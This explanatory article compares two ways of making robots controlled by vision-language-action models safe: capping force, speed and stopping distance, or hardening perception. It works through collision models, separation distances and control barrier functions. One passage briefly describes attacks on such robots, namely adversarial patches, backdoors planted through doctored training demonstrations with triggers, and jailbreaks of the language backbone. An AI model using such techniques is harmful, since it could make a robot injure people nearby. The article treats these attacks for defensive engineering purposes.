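# Limiting What a Robot Can Do or Hardening What It Sees: Two Ways to Make Foundation-Model Robots Safe

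## Robots run by foundation models and where protection can be added

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to many uses, such as chatbots. In the last few years roboticists have adapted the same kind of network to control robots, usually as a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the red block in the bowl", and outputs motion commands. An older industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer wrote in advance and can check, but a VLA produces a new path from whatever the camera shows, so nobody can list all its possible motions beforehand.

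Engineers can make a robot run by a foundation model safe in two ways. They can limit its motion, so that even a bad command does little damage, or make its perception harder to mislead, so that fewer bad commands arise. Some researchers think both approaches miss part of the problem, because harm often depends on what objects and situations mean, a concern they call semantic safety. Following one command through the robot shows what each approach relies on.

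### From an instruction to a moving arm

Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. People made many of these recordings by steering the robot remotely. This second stage trains the network to give high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a language backbone combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into robot commands.

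*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, a high-level policy first turns that request into a smaller step in words, such as "open the fridge door". The main model then receives the step, images from several cameras and the current positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network attached to the backbone, called the "action expert", outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot often executes only the first part of the chunk before the model supplies a new one.

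Each action in the chunk is a target, such as a set of joint angles. In the company's earlier *π*0.6* (2025), the action expert produced joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second, while the model chose the next step in words less often. At 50 per second, a chunk of 50 actions covers one second of movement.

A low-level controller turns each target into movement. It compares the target with the joints' measured positions and calculates how hard each motor should push, typically several hundred to a thousand times a second. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a simulated test of general-purpose models as robot operators, the model picks a pose for the gripper and how long to spend moving toward it, and an "operational-space controller" handles the movement. (Operational space is the three-dimensional space in which the gripper moves, as opposed to the list of joint angles.) This kind of controller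 can work without a camera, using only proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joint positions, speeds and torques.

These differences in speed matter for safety. If a person reaches onto the table just after the camera takes a picture, the robot carries out the rest of the chunk without accounting for the hand. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot can hide the delay by moving while it computes its next decision, but someone must then decide when a new observation should replace the actions already under way. They say slow planning and fast correction of contact can coexist as long as the outputs stay consistent.

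### How flow matching produces a chunk

π0.7 and several other leading policies generate their chunks by a method called flow matching. It deals with the fact that people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators went round the left of a vase and half round the right, a network that learns the average will steer into the vase. Flow matching lets the network settle on one route. In training, the developers take a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

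A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the robot's observation, and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated motion. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration, so the computation starts from fresh noise. It uses the network to compute a direction, takes a small step that way and repeats, for example ten times with steps of 0.1. The final result is the chunk.

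*π0* (2024), an early VLA of this type, uses the method because it is precise and can represent several distinct ways of acting, which suits fast and dexterous tasks. The method adds delay, since every step needs another pass through the action expert. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the actions the robot has just executed instead of from noise. When the starting point is random noise, the same image and instruction can produce different motions on different runs, so one successful test on a given scene is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

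Some robots of this kind have no dedicated VLA. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee connected the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and that it painted a good Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations. Other robots use "world action models", which predict the next camera views along with the actions, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The lower half of the chain is much the same in all of these designs. A model sends targets to a controller, which drives the motors toward them.

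### Where the protections attach

Actuator-side protection means any mechanism that restricts the commands or forces reaching the robot's motors, whatever the policy (the component that chooses actions, here the VLA) proposes. Perception-side defense means any mechanism that keeps disturbed or manipulated sensor input from changing what the policy does. The table shows where each fits in the chain. The rates are typical and vary a good deal between robots.

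| Point in the chain | Typical rate | Protection that can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Tens per second | Perception-side: detecting or repairing disturbed images |
| The VLA itself | One to several chunks per second | Perception-side: training on disturbed images |
| Actions on their way to the controller | About 50 per second | Actuator-side: safety filters and shields, which replace an unsafe action with a safe one |
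| Controller and motors | Several hundred to 1,000 per second | Actuator-side: limits on force and speed, emergency stop |

Some methods involve both perception and the actuators. A torque limit that uses only joint sensors is purely actuator-side. A filter that slows the arm whenever a hand comes near is also actuator-side, because it restricts the motors, but it often needs a camera to locate the hand. The same is true of a control barrier function, a mathematical rule for how fast a robot may approach the edge of its safe states, when that edge is an obstacle that only the camera can locate. If the filter and the policy share that camera, a smear on the lens can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A runtime monitor, which watches a working system and raises an alarm, can also involve both sides by examining the images or the network's internal activity and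 then stopping the arm.

A method's label is therefore less informative than it seems. For any actuator-side method, we also need to know what it measures and with which sensor.

### Four ways a robot can come to do harm

The simplest source of harm is policy error on clean input, where the model outputs a bad motion even though the camera works and the scene is ordinary. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those would be dropped objects and missed grasps, but in a hospital some would be more serious. Hardening the robot's perception does little to prevent these mistakes because there is no disturbance to remove.

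Robots can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, where nobody intends any harm but the scene differs from the training data. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took VLAs that did well on a simulated tabletop benchmark and changed one thing at a time. π0 completed 94.2% of the original tasks, but only 15.8% when the outside camera was moved and 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. Changes in lighting hurt it much less, leaving 79.6%. Having a second viewpoint helped a great deal. When the outside camera moved, another model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 59.7%, while a version without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. π0's collapse after a change of starting pose suggests that robustness takes more than better images, since the main change was to the robot's own body.

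These results are from 2025, and newer models can handle more. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from its training. This widens the range of situations the model can handle but doesn't show where that range ends.

Deliberate manipulation is different because an adversary looks for the worst case. The best-known example is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern designed to make a vision system fail when the camera sees it. Li and colleagues also cover backdoors, in which an attacker adds doctored demonstrations to the training data so that a later cue, such as a particular object in view, triggers a wrong motion. The cue can also be a joint reading, so an attacker does not always need the camera. Errors also build up, because one corrupted image can lead to a bad action chunk that leaves the arm in an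 unusual position, and the next decision starts from there.

Harmful instructions can cause a robot to hurt someone even when its vision and motors work properly. Li and colleagues note that a VLA inherits the weaknesses of language models because its backbone is one. These weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The person giving the instruction may also mean well. Rachman and colleagues open with an imagined care-home resident who asks a robot for a bath, "nice and toasty". The robot could scald the resident even if it saw everything correctly and moved gently.

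After an accident, it can be hard to tell which of the four caused it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been poor, or the command may have arrived late, and the missed grasp looks the same in each case. An engineer who wants to know which protection would have helped needs records from each part of the chain.

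### What LIBERO measures

Most of the numbers in the debate come from LIBERO, the benchmark that Fei and colleagues altered. It is a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, mostly on a tabletop, divided into four suites. One suite varies the arrangement of the objects, one varies the objects themselves, one varies the goal, and the fourth has tasks with several steps. The score is the share of attempts that complete the task. Researchers like LIBERO because it is cheap to run, repeatable and already widely used.

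Many models now score close to 100% on LIBERO, but Fei and colleagues found that a high score can overstate a model's ability. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite that varies objects. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup used in the original task, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup. The models did need their cameras, since success also fell to nearly zero when every image was black, but much of what they had learned seems to have been where objects usually are. This is a problem for studying defenses, because a method that keeps a LIBERO score high under attack may be preserving a memorized movement.

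Other limits come from the simulation itself. The simulated scenes contain no people, so the benchmark doesn't measure injury or how quickly an arm stops near a person. The simulation normally pauses while the network computes, so if a defense adds a fifth of a second to each decision, the delay doesn't affect the score. A patch that an attacker pastes into a rendered image isn't tested against glare or a crease in the paper. The score counts finished tasks, so an arm that knocks something over on the way can still get a perfect score. LIBERO is good for comparing how much two disturbances, or two defenses, change a policy's behavior, but estimating the rate of harm in a real kitchen requires a different kind of evidence.

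### How many of these robots are at work

Rachman and colleagues estimate that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, and most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines. Counts of newer designs mainly cover humanoids, and they differ widely. In *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), Counterpoint Research reports just over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites the head of a Chinese industry body for more than 40,000 from China alone in the same six months. In December, Vedomosti published later Counterpoint figures in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which add over 16,000 for the third quarter and bring Counterpoint's total for the year past 38,000.

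In Counterpoint Research's breakdown for the first half, over 60% of the robots went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. For 2025, IDC (2026) put more than 85% in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Use is shifting toward places with bystanders, and HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* attributes most of the third-quarter growth to theme parks, shops and public venues.

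Humanoids are only a rough proxy for robots that run on foundation models, because some humanoids perform scripted routines and many VLAs control arms mounted on a bench or a cart. There are fewer clear examples of the models in use. AWS names Telexistence as a company that deploys VLAs today, and HumanoidMegaHub reports that an Amazon model with 62 billion parameters runs on 500 robots. The technology is now used outside the laboratory, but there is not yet a long accident record from which to judge its safety.

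### Where the views part

Without that record, the argument over protection depends on three questions. The first is whether each protection still works when the other fails. A force limit may not be enough once an attacker controls the policy's visual input, and a well-defended policy may not be enough if the limit is missing or set wrongly. The second is how much each protection reduces the robot's performance, since a slow arm may be useless in a warehouse and a heavy image defense may delay every decision. The third is what evidence each protection can give someone who has to approve the robot. A proof about motion holds only under its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, while a test of perception covers only the disturbances that somebody thought to try.

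## The case for limiting force, speed and stopping distance

Engineers developed industrial robot safety methods for machines that could not detect people. They limited how much harm a robot's motion could do, whatever had caused the motion. At first they mostly put the robot behind a fence. Later they capped its speed and force, or made sure it could stop before anyone reached it.

This approach suits a robot run by a VLA because engineers can measure the arm's weight, the top speed of its joints and the time it needs to stop, however unpredictable the network is. A speed cap works the same way whether a bad command came from a policy error, an unfamiliar kitchen, a printed adversarial patch or a malicious instruction.

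### The accidents behind the rules

The first robot-related death in the United States happened at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. Posch (2026) recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that the automated parts store had a fault, so Robert Williams climbed into the rack to fetch parts by hand, and a transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. In 1984 a die-casting operator went past a safety rail to clear scrap from the floor, and the back end of the robot trapped him against a fixed pole. CDC (1985), the US public health agency, noted that neither he nor the other workers seemed to have recognized the gap between the robot and the pole as a hazard. It added that the rail was probably better at stopping people who wandered in than people who meant to enter.

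As far as these accounts show, both robots were carrying out their normal motions with a person in the way. This pattern is common in the wider record. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, and in 32 of them a robot moving under its own power hit the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most of these deaths could have happened even if the robot's policy had been perfect.

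Nonfatal injuries differ from fatal ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examines 77 accidents that US employers reported as severe between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. Milder cases are far more common. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) counted 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. In about a fifth of all claims, the robot had no power, so limiting its motion would not have helped.

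Yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may be part of the reason. That is plausible, but the study counts total claims rather than claims per robot and has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the standards from the effects of better machines or changes in Ohio's factories.

### How a force limit becomes a speed limit

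Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people as long as the contact stays below the threshold of pain or minor injury. Its rules come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. It gives force and pressure limits for each part of the body and a simple collision model that converts them into a maximum speed.

In the model, the robot is a mass m_R that hits a body part of mass m_H, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation. After first contact the spring compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the pair has then lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where v is the speed of the robot relative to the person just before impact and

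μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

All of that energy is now in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Suppose an arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg. The specification estimates its effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, or 12 kg. For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the same limit and doubles it to 280 N for a brief impact. The combined mass μ is 9.2 kg, so under the 280 N limit the arm may hit the chest at up to 0.58 m/s, about a third of the walking speed that safety standards assume.

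The table repeats the calculation for two other body parts. The last column covers a body part that can't recoil, such as a forearm pinned against a tabletop. Here Zanella and colleagues treat the human mass as infinite, so μ equals the robot's 12 kg, and use the lower limit for sustained contact.

| Body part | Sustained force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Top speed, free to recoil | Top speed, pinned |
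|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

A forearm in open space can take a fairly fast hit because it is light and moves away. The permitted robot speed drops by a factor of five if the forearm is pinned against a tabletop. DGUV reports that the risk of pinning hands and lower arms usually determines the design, so the stricter limit matters for the tabletop tasks on which most VLAs train. The guide gives no extra allowance for brief contact with the face, and it asks engineers to lay out the workplace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head.

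These figures are less exact than they look. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful, and the force limits come from a review of injury research. We can infer little from either about a toddler or a frail care-home resident. Zanella and colleagues also point out that an arm's effective mass changes with its pose and the direction of impact. The half-mass rule is often too cautious, but in some poses it underestimates the mass and allows the arm to move too fast. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later impact experiments that the standards committees plan to use in the next revision.

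Engineers also measure the force and pressure of contact by driving the robot into a fixed instrument with a spring matched to the body part. If either is too high, they slow the robot, pad it or change its shape. The procedure doesn't involve a camera, and joint sensors are enough to enforce the limit, so it still works in the dark or with a patch in front of the lens.

### Stopping before contact

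Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact altogether. It keeps the robot far enough from a person that it can always stop in time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) builds the required distance S from five parts:

S = H + R + B + C + Z

H is how far a person travels while the system reacts and the robot stops, so it equals the person's speed multiplied by the sum of those two times. R is how far the robot moves during the reaction time, and B is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

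*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small UR5 arm. The hand moves at 0.8 m/s and the robot at 0.3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. The hand covers 18 cm in the combined 0.23 seconds. The robot moves about 2 cm before braking and, if it slows at a steady rate, another 2 cm while braking. Adding 8 cm for C and 4 cm for position errors brings the total to about 35 cm.

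More than half of that distance comes from the person's own movement, so it depends heavily on the assumed human speed. At 1.6 m/s, the usual figure for walking, the distance grows to 53 cm. If the system that locates people took an extra fifth of a second, the original 35 cm would become 57 cm.

Factories usually use a laser scanner to slow or stop a robot when someone approaches. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a horizontal scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are empty, slows proportionally as someone crosses the outer field, and stops when they enter the inner one. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* replaces the fixed inner field with spheres around each part of the arm, which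 grow as the arm speeds up. Safety stops made production take 11% longer. Because the system used learned components, this is some evidence that the method can constrain a learned policy without ruining its output.

Keeping a safe distance depends on detecting the person. If the sensor misses someone, the system has no distance to compare with S, and the arm continues at full speed. An industrial scanner is separate from the policy's cameras, so an image that fools the VLA does not also fool the scanner. But a horizontal scanner covers only one plane, and *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* concludes that collision avoidance needs to detect individual hands and feet. Force limiting works without detecting anyone, but it means accepting that the robot will sometimes hit people.

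The two methods combine easily because each produces a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) inverts the separation formula to calculate the highest safe speed at the current distance, and presents this alongside the speed limit from the collision model. A robot could move quickly while nobody is near and slow to the collision model's limit as a person approaches. But if the detector fails while the arm is moving fast, a collision could exceed the force limit, so the arm is safe without detection only if it always stays within the collision model's speed limit.

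### Safety-rated controllers and ways of stopping

A speed cap inside ordinary software is only as dependable as that software. In industrial robots, a safety-rated controller therefore enforces the limits, typically a separate computer with two channels that check each other. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for such controllers, grades each safety function from performance level a to e. The grade depends on how the channels are arranged, how long parts last, what share of dangerous faults the system detects and how well it resists common-cause failures. Level d, the usual requirement for robots, means an hourly chance of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

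A manufacturer can calculate such a figure from component data without knowing anything about the VLA, whose failure rate would take an enormous amount of testing to establish. This may be the best argument for the approach. But the figure applies only to the function, such as "keep the tool below 0.58 m/s", and doesn't show that 0.58 m/s was the right limit.

DGUV also instructs testers to switch off any speed or force limit that is not itself a safety function, or else assume the worst speed and force the robot can produce. The rules therefore give no credit for training a VLA to move gently or instructing it to be careful.

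Robot stops fall into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the robot to rest, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to bring the robot to rest, but leaves the power on afterwards. Cutting power is the simplest method to certify. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency stop that cuts power through two monitored switches. The complete chain from button to motor has about seven dangerous failures per billion hours.

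The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, took up much of the guidance on collaborative robots. Zanella and colleagues report that it includes the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found new safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, along with a first section on cybersecurity. The new edition also requires only performance level b for an arm with a mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 0.25 m/s, while all others need level d.

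The committee also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because an arm that is harmless when holding a foam block can be dangerous when holding a drill. The standard covers only industrial settings. Hartmann and colleagues list medical robots, household products and service robots for the public among its exclusions, but many developers hope to use general-purpose robots in these areas.

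### Arms that give way

Limits on speed deal with the first blow. What happens next depends on how the arm responds to an obstacle. With an ordinary position controller the motors push harder and harder, because the gripper still hasn't reached its target. Compliant control makes the arm yield. In its most common form, impedance control, the force grows only in proportion to the remaining distance, as if a spring connected the gripper to the target:

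F = K(x_target − x) − Dv

K is the stiffness of this virtual spring, and D is a damping term that resists speed. Suppose a VLA places its target 5 cm inside someone's forearm. If K is 500 N/m, the arm settles at a steady push of 25 N, but at 10,000 N/m the push would be 500 N, about three times the sustained limit. If the controller also restricts how far the target can lead the gripper, the steady push is capped whatever the network outputs. The initial impact still depends on mass and speed.

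Other controllers limit energy directly. In the chest example, the 12 kg arm can carry about 2 joules of kinetic energy. A "virtual energy tank" gives the controller a fixed budget of joules to put into the motion, and once that runs out, the controller can't add more. Zanella and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) completed its task within such a budget. They also warn that engineers can misuse the idea by setting a very large budget, which satisfies a mathematical proof of stability but allows almost any motion. Even a modest amount of energy can hurt someone if the robot releases it quickly, so some designs also limit power.

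A soft body helps for the same reason a soft virtual spring does. MIT's *New control system teaches soft robots the art of staying safe* describes a flexible arm whose controller also keeps the contact force below a set limit. The arm pressed on a soft surface, traced a curved object and handled fragile items while a person nudged it. Daniel Bruder, a University of Michigan engineer outside the project, said softness alone may no longer be enough as these robots become faster and stronger.

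Neither experiment involved a VLA, and the MIT team lists learning-based control as future work. The physics doesn't depend on where the targets come from, so a force ceiling should hold for a VLA too. The VLA's task performance is less certain, because a policy trained on a stiff arm may perform badly when the gripper no longer goes exactly where it is sent.

### A knife in the gripper

The collision model assumes fairly blunt contact, but a general-purpose robot may be holding something sharp. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application.

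Under the pressure limits, the permitted speed falls quickly as the contact area shrinks. On the breastbone the limit for a brief impact is 240 N per square centimeter. An edge that touches half a square centimeter may therefore press with 120 N instead of 280 N, which lowers the 12 kg arm's permitted speed from 0.58 to 0.25 m/s. A knife tip that touches a hundredth of a square centimeter may press with only 2.4 N, which limits the arm to 5 mm per second. Even that speed is too high to rely on, because the researchers measured pain from pressure and did not study cuts. The formula is even less suited to a hot pan, because it has no term for temperature and a hot pan can burn someone at almost any force.

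Safety engineers have long answered this by assessing the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. DGUV advises against large, angular or heavy workpieces in force-limited cells and asks for contact loads to be checked again whenever the program or parts change. That works when a cell handles the same part for years. With a VLA, however, every new request can amount to changing the program, and the robot may pick up an object that no assessor considered.

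An operator can still keep blades and hot pans out of reach, or set the speed for the worst object in the room. The controller can also detect some changes without a camera. If the arm lifts 7 kg instead of 2 kg, the controller can detect the extra weight from the joint torques and lower the chest speed from 0.58 to 0.51 m/s. Sharpness and heat don't show up in joint torques, so to adjust for them automatically, the robot has to recognize what it is holding or carry extra sensors. The objection therefore succeeds against a single force limit for a robot that may hold anything, but is much weaker where the set of objects is fixed.

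### When cutting the power causes the harm

An arm bolted to a bench can brake and stay put when it loses power, but a walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap". The traditional safe state needs no energy or computation, while a balancing robot needs both to stand still.

Researchers built a 3 by 1.5 meter work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid and guarded the cell's open side with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. Certified parts handled everything up to the stop command, but halting and keeping balance depended on the robot's own uncertified control software. The worst-case delay between someone crossing the light curtain and the robot standing still was about 1.1 seconds, and the robot's halt took up to 1 second of that. A robot with one foot in the air must finish the step before it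 can stop.

A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 meters in that time, more than the width of the cell, and the required distance grows if the robot is walking toward the curtain. Ding and colleagues cut communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging but too few to establish a failure rate, and they don't claim one for the robot's part of the chain.

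Agility Robotics, an American company, has dealt with this problem in several generations of its humanoid Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if communication failed. The company next put a safety controller on board that could step in when the main software made a bad decision, and added a category 1 stop so Digit could come to rest before losing power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) gives the controller's rating as performance level d. The company still kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

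Agility wants to remove the barriers around its robots partly for commercial reasons. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argued that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. In September 2026, the company unveiled Digit 5, a robot meant to work near people without barriers. It uses new sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting is a sensible response to the fail-passive gap because a seated robot doesn't have as far to fall.

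Agility calls this "cooperative" safety. Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, told Tech Briefs (2025) that a cooperative robot shares a space with people but does not handle the same object as a person at the same time. She called handling an object together "collaborative". Warehouse carts stop whenever someone comes close, but she said this method suits humanoids poorly because their value lies in touching things.

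Digit 5 therefore gives up a protection that worked without perception and relies on detecting people instead. Agility Robotics accepts that this requires measuring how often the AI fails and continuing to monitor its failures after deployment. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for Digit, but earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how often the new detector will miss a person.

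## The case for correcting actions with control barrier functions

Speed and separation monitoring usually slows the whole robot when a person comes near, even if the arm is moving away from them. A control barrier function (CBF) limits only the part of a motion that brings the robot closer to danger and leaves the rest of the policy's action alone. An arm can therefore move quickly past a bottle but has to slow down when heading straight for it.

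Control engineers developed the method for machines with hand-designed controllers. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, where a car must perform well while staying in safe states. Since 2025, several research groups have put the same kind of filter between a VLA and the robot arm it controls.

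### How fast a robot may approach an edge

The method needs a model of how the robot moves. Let x be the robot's state, such as the position of its gripper, and let u be the command, such as a velocity. The standard model is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f gives the change that happens without any command and g gives the effect of the command. An engineer then chooses a function h(x) that is non-negative on the safe set, the states that count as safe, and negative everywhere else. For a gripper near a bottle, h can simply be the gap between them in meters.

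In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h never decreases at the edge, where h = 0. As a rule for a robot, this comes too late, because the arm could travel at full speed until the gap closed. Forbidding any decrease in h would be safe but useless, since the gripper could never get closer to the bottle than it already was. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the modern compromise:

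dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the edge quickly when h is large, but the permitted speed shrinks with h and reaches zero at the edge.

The proof is short when α(h) = kh for some positive constant k. The condition is then dh/dt + kh ≥ 0. Multiplying by e^(kt) turns the left side into the rate of change of h·e^(kt), so that product can never fall below its starting value. This gives

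h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt)

The right side stays positive forever if the robot starts inside the safe set. If a bump pushes the robot outside, h is negative, so −kh is positive and the condition forces h back up toward zero. Ames and colleagues prove both properties for general α, provided h has a nonzero slope at the edge and the controller doesn't change abruptly.

They also prove a converse. If any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, then h satisfies the condition for some α. An engineer who adopts the rule therefore doesn't lose any such set that another method could have protected.

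### Finding the nearest safe action

Many commands usually satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal by solving a small optimization problem at every update:

minimize ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out, where ∇h points in the direction in which h grows fastest. The constraint is linear in u because the filter has already measured x. Since the objective is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very quickly. If the policy's action already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged.

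Suppose a gripper is 5 cm from a bottle and α(h) = 10h, where h is the distance in meters. The gripper may approach at no more than 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 m/s. If the policy commands 0.8 m/s toward the bottle and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter lowers the 0.8 to 0.5 and keeps the 0.3. At 1 cm, the limit is 0.1 m/s. The filter does not change a command to move away, whatever its speed.

The factor of 10 is the engineer's choice. A factor of 2 would slow the gripper to 0.1 m/s when it was still 5 cm away, which is a nuisance on a crowded table. A larger factor allows faster work close to objects but requires harder braking. With a factor of 10 and the gripper approaching at 0.5 m/s, the speed limit drops at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. An arm that can't brake that hard will exceed the limit even if every command obeys it.

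An obstacle's movement toward the gripper also counts against the allowance. If someone pushes the bottle toward the gripper at 0.3 m/s, the gripper may approach at only 0.2 m/s. If an object approaches at 1.5 m/s, the gripper has to retreat at 1 m/s. When the arm can't move that fast, the quadratic program has no solution, and the robot's response depends on the fallback the engineer built in.

### When the updates come too slowly

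The proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a real computer does so at intervals, and the arm holds each command until the next one arrives. With 20 updates a second, the gripper in the example moves at 0.5 m/s for 0.05 seconds and covers 2.5 cm, which is half the gap. The new limit is 0.25 m/s, so the next step covers at most 1.25 cm. Each step at most halves the gap, so the gripper never reaches the bottle. It does get closer than it would under continuous correction, which would have left a gap of at least 3 cm after the first step.

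At 10 updates a second, the first step covers the 5 cm and the gripper touches the bottle. At five a second, one step is 10 cm long, so the gripper hits the bottle halfway through, even though the command satisfied the condition when the filter calculated it. With α(h) = kh and an interval T between updates, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − kT if the gripper moves at the limit. The rule therefore works only if kT is at most 1.

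Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive conditions that remain valid between updates. With the sign of h used here, one of them is

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and η is a bound on how sharply the decrease in h can speed up between updates. In the bottle example the gap closes at a steady rate, so η is zero, and with γ = 0.5 and T = 0.05 the formula becomes the 10h rule. A gripper that rotates while it moves may need a positive margin. The price is a strip of safe space that the robot can't use. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning, Breeden and colleagues completed maneuvers that failed under an older, more cautious margin.

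*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead proves that, if the error from holding commands is small enough, the system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. An engineer can allow for this by making the safe set a little smaller than necessary. With either approach, the filter must check each action in the VLA's current chunk against a fresh measurement of the arm's position, rather than wait for the next chunk.

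### How AEGIS turns a picture into a constraint

In the bottle example, the filter already had the bottle's position, but a VLA's images and instruction don't include a list of obstacles with coordinates. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) solved this problem with AEGIS, a filter that engineers can attach to an existing VLA without retraining it.

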